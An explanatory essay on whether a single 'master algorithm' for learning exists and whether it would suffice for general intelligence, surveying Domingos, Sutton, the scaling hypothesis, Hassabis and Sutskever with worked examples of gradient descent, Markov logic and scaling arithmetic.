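# Is there a master algorithm for learning, and would it be enough for general intelligence?

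## What a master algorithm would be

A master algorithm is a hypothetical computer program that could learn anything for which there is data to learn from. The name comes from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who proposed the idea in a popular 2015 book about machine learning. His hypothesis, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *The Search for the God Algorithm* (2015), was that everything people know or will ever know "can be derived from data by a single, universal learning algorithm". A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns data or experience into a model that makes predictions or acts. In a modern spam filter, for instance, a learning algorithm works out the rules for recognising junk mail from examples of junk and ordinary mail, instead of a person writing them.

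Domingos did not claim to have found the master algorithm. In *The Master Algorithm*, he introduces it with the words "if it exists" and describes his own design as "not yet the Master Algorithm", though he thought it the closest anyone had come. In a talk at Google about the book, he said that he and his colleagues had not yet succeeded, and that major ideas would still be missing even after somebody had merged the five existing schools of machine learning into one. Ten years later, *Tensor Logic* (Domingos, 2025) proposed a programming language that expresses neural networks and logical rules as the same kind of equation. The newsletter Turing Post, whose writer had talked with him, reported that he considers this language the closest realisation of the master algorithm so far. Its user still has to specify what a program written in it should learn to get right.

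### How a neural network learns

Most of the argument today concerns neural networks. A neural network is a large formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights. In Domingos's first example, a single artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold. The inputs might be the pixels of a photograph, and an output of 1 might mean "this is a cat". Engineers arrange many such neurons in layers, with each layer feeding the next.

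Suppose the photograph does show a cat, so that the output should be 1, and the network gives 0.2. Any of a million weights could be at fault. Gradient descent, the standard method of training, deals with this in three steps. A formula called the loss first turns the mistake into a single number, for example the squared error, (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. (Backpropagation is the efficient way of computing these rates, starting at the output and working back towards the input.) Finally each weight moves a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss:

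$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose a toy network has one weight of 0.1 and an input of 2, so its output is their product, 0.2. The rate of change of the loss with respect to the weight is 2 × (0.2 − 1) × 2 = −3.2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.32 to 0.42, and the output on the same photograph becomes 0.84. Training repeats this over many examples. Nothing in the rule is specific to cats, and the arithmetic is the same for sound or text, which is a large part of why people take the idea of a single algorithm seriously.

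The transformer is the network design behind most current large models. It processes a sequence of items, which can be words or pieces of words, called tokens, or small patches of an image. Each item becomes a list of numbers that also encodes its position. From each list the network computes three more: a query, a key and a value. In an operation called attention, it compares one item's query with the other items' keys, then updates that item's list using an average of the other items' values, weighted towards the closest matches. In "the cup fell off the shelf and it broke", attention lets the list for "it" take in information from "cup". A small ordinary network then processes each list separately, and the two steps repeat through many layers. In a language model, each item can draw only on itself and earlier items, and the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token.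 The weights that produce the queries, keys and values start out random and gradient descent sets them, so programmers don't have to write rules about pronouns.

Developers first pretrain such a model to predict the next token across a very large body of general text. The loss is high wherever the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answers are already in the text. In the later stages, called post-training, developers shape the pretrained model with worked examples, people's judgments of its answers, and reinforcement learning.

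Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, guided by a reward signal. The model attempts a task, such as writing a short program. An automatic check runs the program and scores it, and the training update makes the choices that led to good scores more probable. The model doesn't need to see a correct solution written by someone else, but it gets much less information per attempt than in pretraining, because it receives one score for the whole program instead of a right answer for every token. A simulated task built for this kind of practice, with an automatic score, is called a training environment. Reinforcement learning is older than language models and doesn't require one. Researchers have used it to train game-playing programs from scratch.

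### Four meanings of "one algorithm"

In *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (SIAM News, 2015), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Domingos's book and called the case for the hypothesis incoherent. He wrote that the arguments use words such as "single", "universal" and "algorithm" in different senses and so support different conclusions. One of Domingos's arguments relies on the uniform structure of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Yet Domingos would also accept a master algorithm that runs several very different algorithms and combines their votes, and Davis pointed out that a uniform cortex is, if anything, evidence against such a design.

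The complaint is fair, but it may show only that several hypotheses share one name. Domingos's own talk provides most of the distinctions needed to separate them, by dividing every learner into a representation, an evaluation and an optimisation. In a neural network, the representation is the network design, which determines what kinds of formula the weights can express. The evaluation is the training objective, meaning whatever the loss or the reward measures. The optimisation is the update rule that changes the weights. Two systems can share any of these without sharing the others. They can also share a single trained model with one set of weights, which is the most demanding thing "one algorithm" could mean.

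Gradient descent trains both a network that labels photographs, built on the older convolutional design, and a transformer that predicts the next word. The two models have different designs and objectives, and they share no weights. It is therefore true that one algorithm handles both vision and language here only if "algorithm" means the update rule. When a chatbot moves from pretraining to reinforcement learning, by contrast, the objective changes from predicting text to earning reward, but the design stays the same and gradient descent continues from the existing weights.

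Research systems mix the senses of "master algorithm" in less obvious ways. *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (2022) describes a single network, with one set of weights, that learned to carry out many unrelated classical computer algorithms. Earlier networks had each specialized in one algorithm or a group with the same flow of steps, and the 2022 network matched the relevant specialists on average. It is a shared trained model, with the small reservation that each task kept its own simple encoder and decoder to get problems into the network and answers out.

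*Universal Hypernetworks for Arbitrary Models* (2026) describes a single network that outputs the weights of other networks. In one experiment, the researchers trained it on six tasks at once, including recognising handwritten digits, classifying news articles and fitting a special function from mathematics. Each task had its own network design, so whether the system counts as one algorithm or six depends on how "algorithm" is defined. The researchers also set by hand how often training drew on each task, from 55 per cent of the time for a set of small photographs down to 4 per cent for each of two graph datasets.

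### Assumptions in the learner, and work by hand

Any set of examples fits many possible rules, so a learner needs some way to choose among them. The assumptions that make it favour some explanations of its data over others are its inductive bias. In an interview, University of Washington's *Uncovering secrets of the "black box"* (2020), Domingos gives the example of a convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture. The network uses the same small set of weights at every position, so what it learns from a cat on the left also applies to a cat on the right. A plain network lacks this assumption and must learn about the two positions separately. Domingos adds that a learner with no prior knowledge could only memorise its data. If he is right, even a master algorithm would have to contain assumptions, and the question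 is how broadly they hold.

Domain-specific engineering is human work that improves a system in one field and does not carry over to others. For example, an engineer might make a spam filter check for the word "free" in capitals followed by four exclamation marks, which improves only the filter. A newer example is a training environment that drills a model in one insurer's claim forms. Some of this work goes into the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts, although a harness can also be quite general. Domingos acknowledged in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* that successful applications take a substantial amount of "black art" that is hard to find in textbooks.

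The boundary between the two is blurry. The assumption built into a convolutional network helps with both holiday photographs and X-rays, but much less with contract law. When asked how his general vision fit with progress on narrow problems, Domingos said in Fast Forward Labs' *Interview with Pedro Domingos* (2015) that a master algorithm should take two inputs, data and knowledge, and that the knowledge could be weak or strong. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If people can supply as much knowledge as they like for each new field, a success there could be due mostly to that knowledge rather than to the algorithm.

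### General intelligence, and two separate claims

General intelligence here means the ability to learn and perform the range of cognitive tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. A new employee can learn a firm's peculiar filing system from a few examples and still know it a month later, without having forgotten how to write a letter. Learning it from a few examples shows sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Retaining it shows continual learning, which is learning new things during use, lastingly and without losing old skills. If the standard were instead a fixed list of tasks, developers could in principle build a training environment for every item and train a model until it passed, and a single learning method might well be enough. But that model could still be bad at both sample efficiency and continual learning.

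Domingos uses a different standard, because what he means by "all knowledge" includes a cure for cancer, which no human has. A system could fall far short of that and still be as generally intelligent as a person, so failing to find his algorithm would not show that machines cannot have general intelligence.

The hypothesis consists of two claims. The existence claim is that one learning method works across perception, language and reasoning. The sufficiency claim is that such a method, with enough data and computing power, yields general intelligence. Domingos makes the sufficiency claim about his undiscovered algorithm. In a passage quoted in strategy+business' *One Algorithm to Rule Them All*, he calls the algorithm "the last thing we'll ever have to invent" and says that people need only provide enough of the right kind of data.

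One can accept the existence claim and reject the sufficiency claim. The nearest-neighbour method stores its examples and gives each new case the answer of the most similar one. It works on anything for which someone can define similarity, such as pictures, sentences or medical symptoms. Domingos notes that with enough data, and more than one neighbour, it converges to the best possible hypothesis. Yet hardly anyone expects general intelligence from it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, and although most are nonsense, no store of examples will come close to covering the sensible ones. In the same talk Domingos says that each of the five schools has a learner with a mathematical proof that it can learn anything from enough data, and also that none of the five is enough. Both can be true because "enough data" in a proof can be more than the world contains. The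 sufficiency claim is only interesting if "enough" means an amount that somebody could collect or generate.

A master algorithm could also fall short of general intelligence for reasons other than a lack of data. Someone might accept that transformers trained by gradient descent handle images, text and a fair amount of reasoning, and still think that a generally intelligent system needs a lasting memory or some other component that this training will not produce at any scale. Anyone who accepts the sufficiency claim, however, also accepts the existence claim.

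There are three positions on these two claims. The first is that one learning algorithm exists that is enough for general intelligence, given data and computing power. The second is that the algorithm exists but is a core that people must add to. In the best-known version, the 80-20 claim, this core supplies most of what is needed. The third is that intelligence is made of many different parts that need different mechanisms, and that any update rule they share explains little.

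Domingos belongs to the first camp when it comes to an algorithm that nobody has written yet, but he is sceptical of the ones that exist. In the University of Washington interview, he said that deep learning researchers had become too reliant on backpropagation and needed to look for better learning algorithms. On the podcast Eye on AI, he has argued that deep learning alone will not achieve artificial general intelligence.

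## The case that one learning algorithm is enough

People who think one learning algorithm would be enough disagree about which algorithm it is. Domingos thinks nobody has written it yet, and that it will have to combine the strengths of five rival schools of machine learning. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, expects the algorithm to learn from reward and first-hand experience. A simpler view, the scaling hypothesis, is that gradient descent on a large neural network is already the algorithm, and that most of the remaining work is making the network bigger.

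### Domingos's five schools

Domingos starts from the idea that learning is the most important ability a computer could have. He writes in his first chapter that without it, no computer can keep up with a person for long, and "with it, the rest follows". Members of each of the five schools think their own method could do all the learning.

The symbolists use inverse deduction. Deduction derives conclusions from rules and facts, while inverse deduction, as Domingos describes it, searches for rules that would let you infer the conclusion from the evidence. Suppose a database records that Alice is Bob's parent, that Bob is Charlie's parent and that Alice is an ancestor of both. A symbolic learner might infer two rules: a parent is an ancestor, and if x is an ancestor of y and y is a parent of z, then x is an ancestor of z. These rules also work for families outside the database and for any number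 of generations.

The connectionists train neural networks by backpropagation. The evolutionaries imitate natural selection. Their software keeps a population of candidate programs, scores each one on the task, and makes new candidates by combining pieces of the high scorers and adding random changes. This method doesn't need a gradient, so it can change a program's structure as well as its numbers, but it usually has to test a very large number of candidates.

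The Bayesians give every hypothesis a starting probability and multiply it by how probable the data would be if that hypothesis were true. Suppose you think there is a 1 per cent chance that a coin has two heads, and it lands heads seven times running. A two-headed coin always does this and a fair coin does it once in 128 tries, so you compare 0.01 × 1 with 0.99 × 1/128. The chance that the coin has two heads is now about 56 per cent. Finally, the analogizers reason from similar cases. Their favourite method, the support vector machine, keeps only the training examples near the boundary between two categories and classifies each new case by a weighted vote, in which more similar examples count for more.

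Domingos wants to merge the schools because each has solved a problem that the others handle badly. Inverse deduction composes pieces of knowledge into new ones. Backpropagation works out which of a million weights caused a mistake, evolutionary search finds structures, probability handles uncertainty, and similarity lets a learner learn something from very few examples. In *Why the Future of Machine Learning Is a Master Algorithm*, Patel quotes him comparing the missing algorithm to the standard model in physics. Domingos has been inconsistent about where it will come from. He told Patel that the field needs an algorithm that combines the schools, but in the same year he told Fast Forward Labs that the unifying theory would come from ideas nobody had had yet.

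Domingos expects a single learning algorithm to exist, and his favourite analogy is the computer. He told the hosts of Machine Learning Street Talk's *Pedro Domingos* (2025) that before Alan Turing, a machine that could both type and sew would have sounded absurd, but one universal machine turned out to be able to run any program. He is looking for the equivalent for learning. The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because a universal learner has to find the program, while a universal computer only has to run the one it is given.

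His book adds evidence from five fields. The cortex looks much the same throughout, one simple process of evolution produced every living thing, a few short laws cover much of physics, Bayes' theorem gives one rule for updating any belief, and an efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem could be used to solve all the others efficiently.

### Markov logic

Domingos's own candidate in 2015 was Markov logic, which he had developed with Matthew Richardson. Ordinary logic has no room for exceptions: one healthy smoker makes "smoking causes cancer" false as a universal rule. Markov logic gives each rule a weight, so that a world which breaks the rule becomes less probable instead of impossible. The probability of a world $x$ is

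$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(x)\Big)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of rule $i$, $n_i(x)$ is the number of true instances of that rule in the world, and $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With one person and one rule, "smokes implies cancer", which has a weight of 1.5, there are four possible worlds. Only the world where the person smokes but does not have cancer breaks the rule.

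| World | True instances | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes, cancer | 1 | e^1.5 ≈ 4.48 | 0.31 |
| Smokes, no cancer | 0 | e^0 = 1 | 0.07 |
| Doesn't smoke, cancer | 1 | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| Doesn't smoke, no cancer | 1 | 4.48 | 0.31 |

The probability that the person is a healthy smoker is 1/(1 + 3e^1.5), or about 0.07. If you learn that the person smokes, the chance of cancer is 0.31/(0.31 + 0.07), or about 82 per cent. The rule would have no effect with a weight of zero, and as the weight grows towards infinity, the system approaches ordinary logic.

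Gradient descent can learn the weights from data. It raises a rule's weight when the rule holds more often in the data than the model predicts, and lowers it when the rule holds less often. If the smoking rule held for 95 per cent of people in a survey, its weight w would settle where 3e^w/(1 + 3e^w) = 0.95, so w would be about 1.85. The book's blueprint merges several schools rather than just combining the outputs of separate programs. It uses Markov logic as the representation, the probability of the model given the data as the evaluation, and a mixture of genetic search (for the rules) and gradient descent (for the weights) as the optimisation.

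Markov logic is hard to use because inference takes so much computation. With a rule that friends have similar smoking habits, each person's probabilities depend on everybody else's. Ten people with two properties each, and a possible friendship in every ordered pair (including each person paired with themselves), give 2¹²⁰ possible worlds, or about 10³⁶. Approximations help, but Domingos himself now writes that the computation required for inference has held Markov logic back.

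### What Tensor Logic changes

Tensor Logic, his 2025 proposal, combines logic with embeddings instead of probability. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an object, such as the lists inside a transformer. The proposal is based on the observation that a logical rule and a neural network layer perform nearly the same calculation.

Consider the rule that you can get from x to z with one stop if there is a flight from x to y and another from y to z. Write the flights as a table $F$, with a 1 wherever a flight exists and a 0 elsewhere. Then

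$$\text{OneStop}_{xz} = H\Big(\sum_y F_{xy}F_{yz}\Big)$$

The sum counts the airports where you could change planes, and the step function $H$ turns any positive count into 1, meaning "true". With arbitrary numbers in place of the ones and zeros, and a smoother function in place of the step, the same formula describes a neural network layer. Domingos writes out a transformer in about a dozen such equations, and does the same for support vector machines and Bayesian networks. Since every statement has the same form, gradient descent can train any part of a program that the user hasn't fixed.

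A program can also reason with embeddings directly. A temperature setting controls how much it generalizes between similar objects. At zero it makes only strict deductions, and at higher settings it applies more of what it knows about one object to others like it. Domingos says that a program like this is immune to hallucination at a low enough temperature. That guarantee covers only the reasoning, because a deduction from a false fact can still be false. Compressing facts into embeddings also introduces errors. If a program adds up the random embeddings of N objects, each with D numbers, and then checks whether a given object is among them, the result should be 1 for yes and 0 for no, with a typical error of √(N/D). With ten objects and a thousand numbers, the error is 0.1, which is small enough to tell the two answers apart. With a thousand objects in the same space, the error is 1, as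 large as the difference between yes and no, so the check is useless.

The paper has no section on the evolutionary school and no experiments. *Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026) reports some experiments. In one test, the tensor version of a rule gave exactly the same answers as the logical version. In a larger test, the system ranked possible answers to questions about a standard database of general facts. On questions that required chaining facts together, it scored 0.33 on a measure that gives 1 for putting the right answer first, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The researchers weren't trying to beat the best existing methods, and they tested only a simple form of logic.

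An anonymous reviewer for the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence was much harsher, and wrote that none of the paper's claims appeared to be new. The reviewer cited TensorLog, a 2016 system that already turned logical rules into trainable matrix operations. The reviewer used an AI system to compile the list of earlier work, so the entries deserve checking, but the overlap with TensorLog looks serious.

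Tensor Logic offers a common language for learners, but that is still some distance from a universal learner. It can express any computation, as can most programming languages. The claim that a master algorithm exists depends on whether gradient descent can find the right program from a feasible amount of data, and the experiments so far provide little evidence about that. Domingos said on Machine Learning Street Talk that he didn't know how much of AI the language would end up covering.

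### Davis's review

Davis complains in SIAM News that the arguments for a master algorithm use its key words in different senses. A uniform cortex would suggest that one brain uses one update rule. Evolution is an optimiser that ran for billions of years across a whole planet. The laws of physics are short, but that is a fact about the world and doesn't show how to discover them. Bayes' theorem can be used to score hypotheses, but not to generate them. Even if all of this is true, it is unclear what single claim it supports.

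His point about the cortex applies to a master algorithm that combines several different methods by voting. It applies less to Markov logic, which uses one representation, although genetic search and gradient descent still do different jobs there.

Davis also doubted the benefits. Domingos had suggested that a master algorithm could recover physics from the results of perhaps a few hundred key experiments, and Davis thought it would need at least a hundred times as many. Even if the algorithm did derive every scientific theory, he saw no reason why the result would be a unified view of science instead of separate theories. The first objection challenges the sufficiency claim, which depends heavily on how much data the algorithm needs and who picks the "key" experiments. The second doesn't dispute the existence claim.

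Domingos does not appear to have answered the review directly. The closest thing to an answer is his remark to Patel that "we're only going to find out if I'm right by trying".

### The bitter lesson

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, he says, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, did well for a while, and then lost to programs that used search or learning on a larger scale.

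The explanation begins with the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much computation after a decade. If a researcher's computer stayed the same, the only way to improve a program would be to design it more cleverly, and the obvious way to do that is to use knowledge of the problem.

The specialised program can run on the faster computer too, so that arithmetic isn't enough. Sutton also needs the premise that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that stop it making good use of the extra computation. This is plausible for thousands of handwritten rules about chess positions. It is less plausible for a convolutional network's built-in assumption that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in an image, which reduced the computation needed to train larger networks. So the lesson probably holds for some kinds of knowledge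 much more than for others.

Sutton argues that because the contents of minds are endlessly complex, people should build into AI only the methods that can find and capture that complexity. He wants agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Domingos would presumably not go so far, because he thinks a master algorithm should accept knowledge as an input.

The bitter lesson also ranks methods without showing how far the best one will get. A general method could beat every specialised rival and still fall short of general intelligence. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems search and learning can handle, and what people should do about the rest. The essay doesn't answer these questions, and an argument from past contests between methods can't easily answer them.

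### Reward is enough

Two years later, David Silver, Satinder Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, made a bolder claim. *Reward is Enough* (2021) proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. Silver had led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players.

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To find enough food, the squirrel has to recognise nuts, move about in trees, remember where it buried its food and allow for the seasons. It also needs some social understanding, because other squirrels steal. Researchers usually give each of these abilities its own objective, but the squirrel needs all of them to meet a single objective. The paper conjectures that a good enough reinforcement learner, in a rich enough environment, would acquire such abilities by trial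 and error, and that this could lead to general intelligence.

The squirrel example supports the first of these claims much better than the second. It illustrates why an animal that seeks food would need perception and memory, but it doesn't show that a learner starting from nothing would acquire them in a reasonable time. Real squirrels inherit a great deal from evolution. The paper gives no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need. In a bad case, where the only reward is for typing the correct twenty-letter password, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and a wrong guess gives no hint about what to try next. Practical reinforcement learning depends on rewards that arrive often enough to learn from, and arranging them can take a lot of human work.

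Other critics object to representing reward as a single number. *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (Vamplew et al., 2022) argues that an intelligent agent has to balance several conflicting goals, and that combining them into one number loses information the agent would need if its priorities changed. Silver and his co-authors had anticipated part of this objection by pointing out that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals. That works while the weights stay fixed, but an agent that must suddenly care more about safety than speed would do better if it had tracked the two separately.

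*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (David Abel, Will Dabney and colleagues, 2021) also proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose an agent visits two rooms, each with a left and a right button, and its task is to press the same button in both. If left-left and right-right both earn the maximum total, then left and right must each be a best choice in both rooms, so left-right, which fails the task, earns the maximum too. Adding a memory of the first press to the description of the situation fixes the problem, so the limit is hardly fatal, but someone has to notice that the memory is needed. Singh and Doina Precup co-wrote both this paper and *Reward is Enough*.

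### Why Sutton doubts language models

Sutton is dissatisfied with large language models, even though they use a general method and enormous amounts of computation. His reasons follow from the second half of the bitter lesson. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so in his view it contains what people have discovered.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human data is running short in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that a system which imitates people will struggle to go beyond them. They propose agents that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as a user's heart rate for a fitness assistant or exam results for a tutor, and feedback from people would help choose which effects matter. Their early example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind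 system that writes formal proofs. It began with around a hundred thousand proofs from people and generated a hundred million more by practising against a program that checks them.

Sutton went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He said that predicting the next token isn't a real goal, because the prediction doesn't change anything in the world. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an agent that acts and sees the result learns what happens. In ordinary use, the model also gets no feedback that updates its weights when it is wrong. Patel replied that imitation could be a good starting point for reinforcement learning. Sutton answered that people who had started from human knowledge in the past got stuck in that approach and lost to methods that scaled better.

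Patel seems to have the stronger argument here, at least on the existence claim. AlphaProof started from human proofs, and developers now routinely follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. Sutton's complaint about learning during use is harder to dismiss, because reinforcement learning before release doesn't address it.

Sutton's own plan has gaps of a different kind. In 2025 he presented an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge", in which an agent invents subtasks, learns how to carry them out, and learns to predict the results so that it can plan. Every part keeps learning throughout the agent's life, which requires deep networks that can learn continually without deteriorating. Sutton acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable method for that. Like Domingos, he is still missing part of the algorithm he thinks would be enough.

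### The scaling hypothesis

According to the scaling hypothesis, the algorithm already exists. The writer Gwern Branwen set out the strong form in a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which argues that a fairly simple network design that works across many kinds of data will develop increasingly sophisticated abilities as people make it larger and train it on more data with more computation, without anyone having to design those abilities separately.

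A small language model reduces its prediction error by learning first which words are common, then grammar. After these easy gains, it can improve only by learning something harder. For example, remembering similar problems helps only a little in predicting what follows "17 × 24 =" in text the model has never seen, and the reliable method is to multiply. By this reasoning, if enough of human thought leaves traces in text, a model trained to keep improving its predictions should learn to do much of that thinking.

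The measurements behind this are good. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss fell smoothly as networks grew, across sizes that differed by a factor of about a million. When data and training time weren't the bottleneck, the relation was

$$L(N) \propto N^{-0.076}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights. Ten times as many weights therefore lowers the loss by about 16 per cent. The researchers found similar curves for data and for computation.

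The scaling hypothesis turns the claim that a general learning algorithm exists into the claim that it is enough. One method already handles text, pictures and some reasoning, but that doesn't show it will ever do the rest. Under the scaling hypothesis, its remaining failures come from too little data and computing power, and so will shrink along the same curve. "Enough data and computing power" could then no longer excuse every failure, because the amount needed and its cost could be estimated.

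But the curve measures average loss, and linking that to general intelligence requires an extra assumption. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on a difficult piece of reasoning. A model could get every such token badly wrong with little effect on its average loss, so the curve could stay smooth even if the model never learned that reasoning. A supporter can reply that these tokens are what remains to be learned once the model has learned everything easier. That may be right, but learning them could require a very large model, since at an exponent of 0.076, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights. The formula also doesn't specify what loss a generally intelligent system would have, or whether a model trained on a fixed body of text would keep learning after training stopped.

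## The case for a core breakthrough followed by further work

People who hold the middle position think there is a master algorithm for learning but that it wouldn't be enough for general intelligence, though some think it would come close. They think this core is most likely a large neural network, and that more data and computing power alone won't supply the remaining pieces.

The 80-20 claim puts the core's share at about 80 per cent. The phrase has no obvious author, at least in AI. Its numbers come from the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that 20 per cent of causes produce roughly 80 per cent of results, not from measurement. The claim has two readings, so two people could both agree with it and still expect general intelligence decades apart.

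### Two readings of the 80-20 claim

On the first reading, the remaining 20 per cent is routine work, in which engineers connect the model to more tools, collect data in neglected fields and fix whatever breaks. On the second, it takes 80 per cent of the effort.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first 80 per cent took 20 units of effort over 10 years. If the rest is routine, each remaining percentage point takes a quarter of a unit, as the earlier ones did, and the last 20 points take 5 units. If the rest takes 80 per cent of the total effort, the first 20 units were only a fifth of the total, and 80 remain.

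| Reading | Effort remaining | Time at 2 units a year | Time at 16 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is routine | 5 units | 2.5 years | about 4 months |
| The rest takes 80% of the effort | 80 units | 40 years | 5 years |

So someone who holds the second reading can still expect general intelligence fairly soon if they also expect effort to rise eightfold. Effort could also rise gradually. If it doubled every year, to 4 units, then 8, 16 and 32, the total would reach 60 after four years and pass 80 early in the fifth.

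Some of that effort might come from AI itself. In a January 2026 conversation published by the World Economic Forum, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help to build the next generation of models. He added that AI can't speed up every part of the loop, and mentioned chip manufacturing and training time. The arithmetic above has a similar problem, because it assumes that eight times the effort always means an eighth of the time. Directly testing whether an assistant still remembers a client's preferences after a year of other work takes a year, however many people you hire.

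A second calculation shows how misleading "80 per cent" can be. Suppose a job needs ten independent abilities, and a system has each one with probability 0.8. On average it has eight of the ten, which sounds close to finished. The chance that it has all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Raising each probability to 0.9 brings the chance up to only 35 per cent. (The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a long task, where the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls the slow climb in reliability a "march of nines".)

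This result depends heavily on the abilities being independent. If all ten depended on one underlying skill, they would arrive together or not at all, and the chance of having the full set would be 80 per cent. The first reading therefore requires today's failures to have few causes. Commercial success is weak evidence for either reading, because a system with eight of the abilities can be very useful while a person supplies the other two.

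### One or two more breakthroughs

Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, has probably given the clearest version of the middle position. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) might take "one or two more big breakthroughs". His candidates were continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the material a model can draw on at once), and better long-term reasoning and planning. He was sure that large foundation models (broadly trained models such as Google's Gemini) would be part of the final system, and questioned only whether they would be "a key component or the only component".

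That leaves room for the scaling hypothesis, though Hassabis leaned towards needing something new when he spoke to Kantrowitz. In another interview that year, according to the newsletter The AI Corner, he put the chance that the gaps require genuinely new ideas at 50/50. Hassabis said that one or two things might be missing on top of what already works. The newsletter itself added the figure in its heading that the architecture for AGI is 90 per cent solved, which is about as close as anyone comes to stating the 80-20 claim outright.

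His list is longer than "one or two" suggests. In the same conversation with Kantrowitz he called world models essential for AGI. A world model lets a system plan by predicting how the physical world will behave, for example where a glass of water will go if you knock it off a table. He also wanted the kind of physical skill that athletes have. At Davos he added the ability to come up with a good scientific question, which he thinks is much harder than answering an existing one. One breakthrough could cover several of these. For example, a system that learned continually might need no separate fix for memory.

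Hassabis might also add parts that aren't learning algorithms. He is interested in hybrids such as AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with tree search, a procedure for exploring possible moves and the replies to them. People chose that procedure and wrote it into the program. He told Kantrowitz that a system with a lot of hard-coded material wouldn't count as AGI, though he added that this depends on what "a lot" means. The more hard-coded parts a system needs, the closer the middle position gets to the view that intelligence is made of many different mechanisms.

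How much is missing also depends on the standard for general intelligence. Hassabis means a system with every cognitive capability that humans have shown, including Einstein's and Mozart's, and in January he thought current systems were nowhere near it. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I do think we're there", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. Both men run, or have run, companies that sell these systems, and they may disagree about what general intelligence means at least as much as about what the systems can do.

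In January, Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, which still gave his definition of AGI as the full cognitive range of the human brain. Tom's Guide, in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, attributed part of his confidence to progress with agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It also reported his admission that he had meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. As recently as April, he had listed continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as unsolved. The shorter forecast doesn't show which of these problems has become easier, so it is hard for anyone outside the company to check.

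### A flaw in the core

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left and started the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks the missing piece is more basic. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025), he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was now back in an age of research. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

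He thinks the missing piece is the ability to generalize as well as people do. He gave the example of asking a coding model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when you point that out, it brings back the first one. Yet the same model does very well on difficult tests.

Sutskever illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does really well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. Developers choose what a model practises during reinforcement learning, and he suspects they often take inspiration from the tests they want it to look good on. A model that generalizes poorly would then score well on those tests but perform worse elsewhere.

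Sutskever considers generalization a more fundamental problem than others, such as the lack of a good value function, which estimates partway through a task how well things are going. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model that takes a thousand steps down a hopeless path in a proof learns nothing until it has submitted an answer and received a score. With a value function, it could recognise the dead end at step 1,000 and immediately become less likely to start down that path again. Sutskever expects this to make training more efficient, but he said that anything you can do with a value function, you can also do more slowly without one. Developing one is therefore a good example of work for the last 20 per cent, whereas every ability the model has depends on generalization.

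Sutskever takes how well people learn as evidence that a better method exists. Evolution may have given us a lot of built-in help with vision and movement, since our ancestors needed both for hundreds of millions of years, but mathematics and programming are far too recent for that. He infers that people "might have just better machine learning, period". The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a person who learns to program also uses language, planning and spatial reasoning, and evolution had much longer to work on some of those. Sutskever also raises the possibility that neurons do more computation than we think, which could make the brain's efficiency harder to copy.

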